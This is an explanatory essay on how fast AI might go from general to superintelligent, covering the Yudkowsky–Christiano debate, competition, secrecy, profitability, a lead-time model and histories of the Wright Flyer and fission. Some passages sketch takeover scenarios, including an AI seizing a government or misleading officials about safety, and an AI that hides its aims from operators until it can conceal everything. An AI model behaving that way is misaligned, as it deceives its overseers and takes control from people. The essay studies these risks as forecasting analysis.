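# How Competition, Secrecy and Profitability Affect the Speed of AI Takeoff

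## Takeoff speed and the three conditions

AI takeoff is the transition from around artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Researchers have long disagreed about how long the transition would take and whether it would come in small steps or one leap. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question publicly in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

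People who have continued that debate fall into two camps. Gradualists expect that before each powerful AI system there will be slightly weaker ones with nearly as much impact. Fast-takeoff proponents expect a sudden jump around the point where AI becomes generally capable. Much of their disagreement is about economics and secrecy. A sudden leap by one developer looks unlikely if many competitors can see the path to AGI and earn money at every stage of it. It looks much more likely if someone can reach AGI through an approach that the others missed, underfunded or could not see.

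The start and end points of a takeoff are loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them, which accounts for some of the 69-year gap. A takeoff dated from the first milestone could end before one dated from the second begins.

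### Three measures of speed

The oldest measure is calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and sorted the possibilities into three bands. As AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, lists them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also offered a formula, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

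rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. So takeoff can be fast because effort increases sharply, or because improving the system suddenly turns out to be easy.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known gradualist after Hanson, preferred to measure takeoff by economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) The four years must be complete before the one year starts; otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

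World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would include growth far faster than any in the modern record. Under his test, output must double over four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found that this happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably once between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

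The third measure tracks what AI can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

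Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Using a model in which AI speeds up AI research, Davidson put the median time from 20% to 100% at about three years, and he thinks the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. People who accept both figures could still disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast.

### Speed and continuity

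None of this settles how large the individual steps are. A discontinuity is a jump in capability or impact equal to many years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the jump by extending the past trend and counting how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement.

Suppose that AI can do 0.8% of economic tasks at the start of some year, 4% a year later, 20% a year after that and 100% after one more year. The share grows steadily, by about 14% a month, with no sudden jump. But the takeoff on Davidson's measure, from 20% to 100%, lasts only a year. Suppose instead that the share rises by one percentage point a year, except for an overnight leap from 20% to 40%. The leap is a discontinuity equal to twenty years of progress at the usual rate, but the takeoff still lasts sixty years because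 the share has to rise from 40% to 100%.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls the first case "continuous, but fast". *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski safely even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimeter away.

Christiano's test mixes the two properties, because a perfectly smooth curve can pass or fail it depending on how steep it is. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this difficulty, and a reply to the post gave a numerical example. If world output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, since the total rises from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was one eighty-first of human output.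 Over those four years the total went from 1.01 units to 2, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test.

If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from a third of human output to five thirds. Over the four years before that, total output grew by only a third, or by about half if the rest of the economy was growing at 3% a year. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, though it involves no more of a jump than the previous case.

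### The objection to output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has a more basic objection to measuring takeoff by world output. Kokotajlo argues that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before output accelerates. Doubling the world economy requires factories, new products, enormous numbers of cheap AI systems and the consent of regulators. But gaining control of a government, or persuading officials that a faulty safety method works, might require only one very capable system that is very expensive to run.

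Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up substantially until around 1850. Kokotajlo grants that the parallel is loose, and AI may not follow the same order, but the example shows that power can change hands on a large scale with little visible change in world output figures.

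Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion because he expected regulation to keep useful but imperfect AI systems out of the economy. In a 2021 published exchange with Christiano, he said he expected world growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly ended the world. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". On this view, economic output could grow steadily while the underlying technology changed rapidly.

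Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* accepts much of this. It separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and it treats economic growth as a lagging indicator. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Davidson therefore relies mainly on the share of tasks that AI could automate, but concedes that this share is hard to measure, and no statistical office publishes it. Governments do measure output every quarter, but it may change too late to be useful.

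The choice of measure bears on how much warning the world would get. If weaker systems transform the economy for several years first, governments and laboratories can watch them fail in small ways, test safety methods on machines much like the dangerous ones, and change course. If the jump comes first, they have to prepare beforehand, without trial and error, and perhaps while most experts still think that AGI is decades off. A jump also leaves less time for the technology to spread, which makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. But smooth progress doesn't guarantee enough time to respond if it's also fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of change far faster than institutions were designed to handle, and Sarma and colleagues judge that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative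 capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

### Three conditions for a gradual takeoff

The argument for expecting weaker systems to arrive first, and to matter, depends on three conditions. They are easy to conflate because they tend to occur together in a healthy industry, but any one can fail while the other two hold.

The path to AGI must be a *known path*, meaning that many capable actors can identify it and value it correctly in advance. A method that every laboratory has read about in a published paper is still not a known path if only one laboratory believes it will work. Without a known path, an outsider can surprise everybody even when competition and profit are both present. For example, ten rich companies might compete hard and profitably on one approach while all of them dismiss the one that leads to AGI.

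There must also be *competition* along that path, with enough people and money at work that somebody is always close behind the leader. A field is thin if few people or little money are at work in it, however large the field is in principle. Suppose that everyone understands how to build AGI and that every intermediate product sells, but one government controls nearly all the necessary computer chips. Its project could skip the intermediate releases or withhold them, and no rival six months behind would release a slightly worse version. Whether a field is thin also depends on where one draws its borders. Artificial intelligence as a whole can be crowded while only three people are working on a particular idea within it.

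Finally, the path must be *profitable along the way*, so that intermediate systems earn enough to fund the next ones. A bridge doesn't meet this condition. Engineers know how to build one and several firms may bid for the work, but it carries no traffic and collects no tolls until it is finished. If AGI were like that, outsiders could watch its construction and even predict its completion date, but its impact would still come all at once. Investors can make up for missing profits for a while, as they do with bridges, but the world would still get no gradual experience of using the technology.

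All three conditions affect the size of the steps, but they should not be read as slowing progress. More competitors and more revenue bring more effort, which is the numerator in Bostrom's formula. A crowded and lucrative field could therefore reach superintelligence sooner than a neglected one, and in smaller steps.

### What a secret can be

"Secrecy" covers several situations that affect the conditions in different ways. A laboratory may keep its *methods* secret, such as an algorithm, a training recipe, or the trick that made an experiment work. Its rivals then lack part of what they need to catch up, and the laboratory keeps its lead until they rediscover the method, hire away someone who knows it, or steal it. Competition tends to make such secrets harder to keep.

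Secrecy about *capabilities* means that outsiders do not know how good a laboratory's best systems are, perhaps because the laboratory uses them itself and has not released them. Its rivals may have the same methods and even equally good systems. In the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one participant expects the usefulness of AI systems to grow fairly continuously inside AI companies but discontinuously outside them. A takeoff could therefore be gradual for a few thousand employees and sudden for everyone else. Competition does not clearly prevent this, since a company in a close race may have good reason to hide how good its systems are.

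The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" to include ideas that nobody has found yet, as well as those that a few people are guarding. Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship* reports that he divides truths into conventions (which everyone agrees on), mysteries, and secrets (which people can find out). A secret in his sense is important and knowable but not widely known. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that is still undiscovered, and offers the human brain as proof that such a core can exist.

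The first condition, a known path, can fail even if nobody hides anything, because the path may depend on an idea that nobody has discovered. Spies, defectors and inspectors could not find such an idea, and a complete public record of every company's methods and systems would give no hint of it. Competition helps only if some of the competitors are searching in the right area.

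## The argument that a crowded, profitable field makes takeoff gradual

Gradualists expect several competitors to be searching in the right area at once, with none of them far ahead. Christiano made the best-known case for this view in *Takeoff speeds*. He didn't number his premises, but the core of the argument runs like this:

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the very powerful AI itself.
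2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful. It would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. Many capable people are trying to build useful AI, and they will build whatever is within reach and worth having.
4. So somebody builds the slightly worse version first, and profits from it.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse version, which must have had a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to present-day AI. If this holds for every version, the world never goes from ordinary to transformed in one step. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the two sides disagree about the period before powerful AGI exists. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then, whereas fast-takeoff proponents think that something makes weaker systems far less useful. According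 to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it is so weak. Engineers could have built a worse version of almost anything a little earlier, with some part missing or working badly. But the premise sets no minimum on how much earlier. Yudkowsky readily accepted it, and remarked that the worse version might precede the better one by two hours. A gradual takeoff requires the worse version to arrive years ahead and to matter when it does, so the argument depends mostly on the second and third premises.

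Christiano considered whether AGI might depend on one missing ingredient, a "secret sauce" without which nothing works well. He thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology, and that past AI applications, which seemed to him the closest analogies to AGI, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked fast-takeoff proponents for their best historical examples, and Yudkowsky offered several, including the Wright brothers' aircraft, nuclear weapons and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

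### Who pays for the worse version

Christiano argued that if a weaker system is within reach, somebody will want to pay for it even when a better one is coming. Suppose that a project can raise X to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise X/2 and train a weaker system that could radically transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

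If X is $10 billion, the earlier project costs $5 billion and breaks even by earning about $830 million a month from the weaker system until the better one appears. Six months before that, an investor could make the same calculation with $2.5 billion. Ten such steps lead back over five years to a project costing about $10 million. Spending on the largest project would therefore rise fourfold each year, with each system helping to pay for the next, and nobody would have the chance to be the first to spend a large sum. Christiano applied the same logic to military force. If an AGI would let its owner dominate everyone, a rival could have spent less to gain a substantial military advantage earlier, then used it to seize what the later project was building.

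This step depends on how value varies with spending. If $5 billion buys a system that earns nothing because it can't quite do the job, no investor will fund it, and the first project to realize that $10 billion is enough will have no close predecessor. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had assumed smoothness in the technology, in the abilities it produces, and in the world's response to them. He also thought Christiano had assumed that control would not be a problem. A developer that can't safely use the strongest system it knows how to build may have to forgo the profits.

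Christiano agreed that the size of the financial steps matters. In the 2021 exchange, he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of AI research to $1 trillion in a single year.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Human evolution is the most familiar counterexample to the premise that a slightly worse mind is almost as useful. Chimpanzee brains are built much the same way as human brains, but chimpanzees haven't made even a tenth of the progress needed to build a spaceship. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had little effect outside the forest, while the second led to mathematics, guns and nuclear bombs.

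The same essay scales the later step to the length of AI's history. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago, and complex animals became common some 500 million years ago. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. The essay describes the comparison as forced. But an AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double the world economy, so if it were a year away from human level, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

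Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. A chimpanzee's life depends very little on designing tools, doing science or accumulating knowledge across generations, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at those things could go unselected for a long time. When circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, they improved quickly. Natural selection also cannot favor a skill because it will help distant descendants. And it works mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on what they know, even when the group gains a great deal.

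AI developers differ on each count, since they want useful systems from the beginning and will adopt any cheap change that makes a product much more useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have seen such a leap.

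In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named this reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and complained that it had received very little scrutiny despite its influence. His critique depends on whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

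Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both questions is yes. If no simple change would have made chimpanzees much more capable, then no easy improvement was available to natural selection, and the human advantage reflects a real threshold in how minds work. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* concluded that people should then expect a similarly sharp transition as neural networks grow, and wondered why Ngo had moved only slightly away from slow takeoff. If a simple change would have been enough, Christiano can explain the human case, but he has also accepted that a small change in design can produce a very large change in ability. Takeoff then stays gradual only if developers find each such change early, while the systems it improves are still weak. Evidence about chimpanzees cannot show whether they will, because that depends on how AI research proceeds.

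Ngo later defended a narrower version of Christiano's reply. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists mainly because chimpanzees' general intelligence was never directed at the skills behind economically valuable work. Chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture, and selection for applying intelligence to technology is much stronger when there is a culture to learn from and add to. AI systems have had human culture to learn from since the start.

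Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, yet those brains could also design nuclear reactors. He inferred that at some points in the space of possible minds, a small addition makes a mind capable in many new fields at once. He agreed that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when people deliberately aim for generality, but he saw no reason to expect a stage with most of the generality and only a tenth of the impact.

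Christiano argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as soon as they can, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but denied that it led to a gradual takeoff. He argued that a laboratory that sees a weak general system working can give it a hundred times more computing power, whereas a chimpanzee's brain could not grow a hundredfold once it showed promise, and that nothing in Christiano's argument makes the next stage take years.

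Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution makes a sharp jump in ability more credible. It doesn't show whether an AI project would find such a jump late, with no other project close behind. That depends on how many projects are looking and where they look.

### How crowding shortens a lead

A simple model shows how much the number of projects matters. Suppose that n projects work independently and that each has a constant rate r per year of reaching AGI, however long it has already been trying. Together they produce a first success at the rate nr, so the expected wait for the first is 1/(nr). At that point n − 1 projects are still trying, each at the same rate as before, which gives

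expected gap between first and second = 1/((n − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.2, so a project working alone would take five years on average. Suppose also that a successful system doubles in capability every year, and that the second project's system starts at the same capability as the first one did. A gap of g years then puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^g.

| Number of projects | Expected wait for the first | Expected gap to the second | Leader's advantage after that gap |
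|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 32 times |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 5.7 times |
| 6 | 10 months | 1 year | 2 times |
| 11 | 5.5 months | 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 3 months | 3 months | 1.2 times |

With two projects, the winner has an average of five years alone and ends up with a system 32 times as capable as the newcomer's. With eleven, it has an average of six months alone and its system is about 40% more capable, which is more like the lead of one phone manufacturer over another. The first success also comes sooner with eleven projects, after five and a half months instead of two and a half years.

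These are averages, and individual gaps vary widely. With eleven projects, the lead still has about a 14% chance of exceeding a year and a 2% chance of exceeding two. Even with only two projects, the second has an 18% chance of arriving within a year of the first.

The advantage also depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead gives a fourfold advantage, and it would take 41 projects to bring that down to a factor of 1.4. So a number of competitors that keeps the leader's advantage small at the usual pace of progress may be far too few once progress speeds up.

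Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting and took part in the 2021 discussions, looked at data on innovation, market share and income. He thought they indicated leads of months to a few years at the cutting edge of technology, often with one clearly dominant firm. At the rates in the table, one would expect leads of that length with anywhere from three projects to a couple of dozen. Many industries with long lists of competitors may therefore behave as if they had only a handful.

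One possible reason is that competitors are rarely independent. Suppose that ten of the eleven projects share an assumption that rules out the only approach that works. None of the ten can then succeed, so the leader has no effective rivals, and adding ten more projects with the same assumption would not change that. The leader keeps its lead until the others give up the assumption and rebuild their systems. How long that takes depends on whether the leader reveals its method and whether the others believe what they see.

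Even a small chance of a shared blind spot greatly increases the average gap. Say there is a 10% chance that only two of the eleven projects are using a workable approach, and a 90% chance that all of them are. The average gap is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.95 years, which is almost double the 0.5 years from the simple count, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case.

Dependence between projects can also make the gap shorter than the formula predicts. Projects read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and when one succeeds, the rest learn that the goal is achievable and roughly which approach to try, so their rate of success rises. Whether a crowded field behaves like many projects or like one depends largely on whether its members are right about which approach will work.

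### A world without secrets

In his main criticism in 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation Christiano described "perfectly anti-Thielian", meaning that it contained no secrets in Peter Thiel's sense.

Thiel used the idea to explain why innovation outside computing had slowed. As Yudkowsky summarized it, people in developed countries had stopped believing in secrets and recognized only conventions and mysteries. Someone who thinks that way has no reason to look for a new technology. Founders and inventors have to believe that there are still things to discover and that they could discover them. If Thiel is right, a society can leave valuable ideas undiscovered for decades, and the presence of many clever, well-funded people in a field doesn't prove that someone has already looked for them.

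As Yudkowsky spelled out, Christiano's argument assumes that the path to AGI is known, that a wide variety of powerful actors recognize how profitable it will be, and that the surrounding industry can act on that knowledge and has been doing so as early as possible. Under these assumptions, he wrote, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it, because others would have noticed if the path were worth $1 billion.

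Yudkowsky found nothing inconsistent in such a world, and had even written fiction set in one. When a pandemic like Covid-19 threatens there, factories for mRNA vaccines are already in place, because somebody worked out long before how valuable fast vaccines would be and no law capped the price. Production starts as soon as prediction markets indicate the danger. On Earth, the factories were not ready when Covid-19 arrived, and Yudkowsky added that rich countries did not rush to build more once they had most of the doses they wanted.

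The example is good evidence that people don't always act on valuable knowledge, but it is a weaker example of a secret. Experts knew about mRNA vaccines before 2020, and the value of stopping a pandemic was well understood. The failure was in a later item on Yudkowsky's list, the ability and willingness to act. There is also reason to expect fewer such failures in AI. A vaccine factory is a poor investment for a private company if it stands idle for years waiting for an emergency, when governments may hold down prices, whereas a company can start selling a slightly better AI model the same month it is ready.

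Known opportunities that nobody takes are a problem for gradualists, because the unused potential builds up until somebody takes them. Christiano accepted this and said that a hard takeoff was very likely if, for reasons unrelated to what the systems could do, people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that new technologies very often come from places "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Total spending on transport or weapons didn't show how many people were working on a powered aircraft or a chain reaction. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI research while a group with no close rival developed the decisive prototype. The lead-time formula would then need a very small n, even though the industry as a whole looked crowded.

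Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who also joined the discussion, was unconvinced that such secrets are common. He noted that Thiel, an exceptionally successful investor, had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. Those plans had presumably looked plausible to people who understood the details, but Karnofsky did not think that any of the companies had come close to achieving them. Some made money by doing something much less exciting. He thought that anyone who gives AGI by a secret route more than a 5% chance needs some way to avoid giving the same odds to countless other startups that promise to revolutionize an industry.

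### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky also objected to the premise that a slightly worse system is almost as useful. He argued that a system might contain 95% of its successor's technology but have less than 10% of its impact. If an AI needs twenty critical insights, having nineteen does not make it 95% as intelligent, just as a car missing one of its twenty essential parts does not go at 95% of full speed. Even a system with 95% of the intelligence might not achieve 95% of the results.

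He gave examples from business. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also gave the example of an AI whose goal is to act without its operators noticing. If it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, it will do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but if it can conceal everything, it may act. An improvement of a few percentage points in the underlying skill can therefore change the AI's behavior completely.

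The gap between prototypes and products further weakens the argument that a profitable field makes takeoff gradual. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything then on the market, that its developers intended to commercialize later. An earlier version might also have had obvious commercial uses, but regulators and slow-moving customers might have delayed sales so long that it had no time to earn anything.

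Christiano replied that, under his second premise, earlier systems could do practically the same things as the dangerous system, only more slowly or less well. If some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off. He had no strong view about whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology.

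On this reading, the Bitcoin example does not refute the premise if people had other, clumsier ways of sending money online, whether or not those shared Bitcoin's design. But the premise is also a stronger claim about AI than it first appears, because it requires every dangerous ability to have a slow or partial form that is useful in itself. That seems right for writing software, where a mediocre assistant saves some time and a better one saves more, but doubtful for concealment. Partial concealment is of no use to the AI, and it gives the operators no reason for alarm if they never see it.

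### Hard work and large returns

Christiano said he had only a vague sense of Thiel's concept of secrets, and restated his own position as two beliefs. The first is that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that larger returns generally draw more people, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about sociology.

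He said that only one of the two beliefs has to be true to prevent a surprise. Suppose a small group discovers something everyone else has missed. If the discovery needs years of further work before it matters, others have time to notice and catch up. If it could matter quickly, the prize was probably large enough to have already attracted other people to the area. A secret leads to a sudden leap only when both beliefs are false, and somebody finds a small idea with an enormous and immediate effect where hardly anybody else was looking. If each belief were false one time in five, independently of the other, both would be false one time in twenty-five.

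Christiano had a further reason to trust this pattern in large fields. The more people have searched an area, the more likely it is that any big improvement will take a great deal of effort, because the easy ones have already been found. Individual AI projects often make sudden gains, for instance when their developers learn of a training technique they had not been using. The best systems in the world rarely do, because their developers already use such techniques. He proposed a test that compares the cost of research with the value of what it produces. Nobody should be surprised when research produces something worth much less than it cost, or even ten times more in a case picked for its success. Proponents of fast takeoff should be able to point to something more surprising, which is research that produced something worth vastly more than it cost.

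However, the two beliefs are less independent than the calculation suggests. People are drawn to an approach by the returns they expect, which may be very different from the actual returns. If everyone thinks an approach is worthless, nobody will pursue it, however large the prize turns out to be. A mistaken consensus about the path therefore defeats the second belief completely. The first still stands, but the whole argument then depends on it.

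How well it can do that varies by industry. In solar power or nuclear fusion, turning a good idea into a profitable plant takes years of engineering. In software it takes less time, which is one reason small startups so often beat established companies there. It could take even less for an AI that doesn't need a polished interface or compatibility with its customers' other programs. But the first version of a new kind of AI might be extremely slow or expensive to run, and making it practical could take as long as other engineering does.

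Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's conclusion also depended on AGI costing something like $100 billion, several parties investing $10 billion first, and the $10 billion bringing large benefits because progress increases smoothly with spending. In Yudkowsky's experience, "a lot of work" sometimes meant 20 people, or 200, and core research teams often stopped getting more productive beyond about 50. A project of that size could be finished before anyone else thought it worth copying.

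He also doubted that large returns reliably produce close competitors. On his account, Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple who was 90% as good at the job and could not find one, despite having billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money to offer. Humans are all built to nearly the same design, so if the best of them are this far apart in ability, the best of a few dozen AI projects might be even further apart.

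Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had searched so hard, and noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain the case, since a great chief executive has to be exceptional in several respects at once and the number of candidates falls extremely fast with each added requirement. Christiano did not see why differences between people should reveal much about technology when there was so much direct evidence of how technologies improve. The exchange still shows that counting entrants is a crude way to measure competition, because only those within reach of the leader shorten its lead.

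### The well-travelled road

Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might not depend on a secret. The first workable path might extend an approach that had already made earlier investors rich, whose first steps were once secret but which dozens of competitors now followed. He could also imagine, a little less easily, that AGI lay in exactly the direction the gold rush was heading. In the history he knew, someone usually had to depart from the popular forecast, but he admitted that historians may prefer to write about those cases.

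His model for such a path was the semiconductor industry, where huge investments and many small innovations add up to steady improvement. Even there, competition had not eliminated leads. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of rivals that were spending billions to catch up, and Intel had been ahead before that. The gradualist picture would hold fully only if AGI came from innovations so small and numerous that nobody could build up even that kind of lead.

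Yudkowsky thought that even this world would end in disaster, and he objected to treating it as the default. Assuming that AGI will come from the kind of work many developers are already doing means claiming to know the path to AGI before anyone has built it. Christiano thought he had good grounds for this claim, because he saw the difference between modern and future AI as one of degree, of the kind that ordinary improvements cover. Others still reject that premise. Steven Byrnes, for example, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a very different kind of AI than today's large language models.

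## The Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile

Nobody can check in advance whether the path to AGI is already known, but past inventions show how a small group can get ahead of a larger field and how much it gains. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that two of his examples, the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear chain reaction, had forerunners. An almost critical atomic pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced hardly any net power. The Wrights built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't versions of it that flew 80% slower.

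### Who was trying to fly

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and began working on flight in 1899. Several people with more money had already tried. Hiram Maxim, who invented the Maxim gun, spent tens of thousands of pounds on a giant steam-powered machine that broke free of its guide rails in 1894. The French war ministry paid for Clément Ader's bat-winged aircraft until it failed its trials in 1897. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department and about $20,000 from the Smithsonian. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on December 8. The Wrights flew nine days later, having spent a little under $1,000.

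The Wrights' advantage over Langley was what they knew about wings and control. Their engine produced only about 12 horsepower, while his produced about 52. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, so in the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings. They also worked out that the figure engineers had used for air pressure since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high.

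The Wrights thought the pilot should balance the aircraft continuously, as a cyclist does, while most of their rivals wanted one that would keep itself level. The Wrights' pilot twisted the wings to roll the aircraft, and used a rudder to steer it and an elevator to pitch it. The patent they applied for in March 1903 covered this control system and didn't include an engine.

Some of the Wrights' knowledge got out before their first powered flight. In April 1903 Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with them, described their gliders to an audience in Paris. French experimenters built copies that flew badly, and one, Robert Esnault-Pelterie, gave up twisting the wings because he thought it was dangerous. The French had heard the central idea, but they lacked the measurements behind it and had no strong reason to believe in it.

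### A secret or a small prize

The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. By October 1905 they could stay up for about 39 minutes and cover 24 miles. They then stopped flying for two and a half years because they were afraid that somebody would copy the aircraft before a customer signed a contract. The US Army had turned them down, and they had no contract until 1908. In 1909 the Army paid them $30,000 for its first airplane.

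Their rivals had almost caught up by then. Alberto Santos-Dumont made short flights in Paris in the autumn of 1906. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit in January 1908, more than three years after the Wrights' first full circle. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909, less than four years after their 24-mile flight. The brothers' lead was therefore between three and four years, and they spent much of it looking for buyers instead of flying. Airplanes took even longer to have much practical effect. Armies used them for reconnaissance in 1914. The first scheduled airplane service for passengers opened in Florida in January of that year and closed after about four months. Airlines struggled to make money from passengers alone until the Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936.

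In the discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger set out two ways to read this history. On one reading, the Wrights knew a Thielian secret. On the other, many people could see that somebody would eventually build an airplane and knew where to look for the remaining secrets, but they could also see that the inventor wouldn't earn much from it. The Wrights pursued it, on this reading, because they cared about flying.

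Christiano's view was close to the second reading. He agreed that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but thought the Flyer had to get much better before it was important. He thought the work would turn into an industry as the Flyer improved, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on it in 1903.

The earnings fit Christiano's account well. The failures of the Wrights' rivals fit it less well, because Langley had about seventy times their money, wanted to succeed, and still chose the wrong approach. If the right approach had been common knowledge, he should have succeeded. Governments also didn't consistently think the prize was small. The American and French militaries paid for aircraft that didn't work, and the US Army then rejected one that did. The Wrights had few rivals, and those rivals were also mistaken about how to build an aircraft, so the case can't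 show which mattered more. The difference matters for AI because more money would bring in more competitors but might not correct their mistakes.

### Fission, from journals to secrecy

Nuclear fission had a much larger effect much sooner. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938 and published their results the next month. Physicists everywhere then wanted to know whether a uranium nucleus split by a neutron releases more than one new neutron, because those neutrons might split further nuclei in a chain reaction.

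Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, urging physicists to keep research on chain reactions out of the journals. Joliot-Curie's group still published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission in April (the correct figure is about 2.5). Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive far more powerful than any in use.

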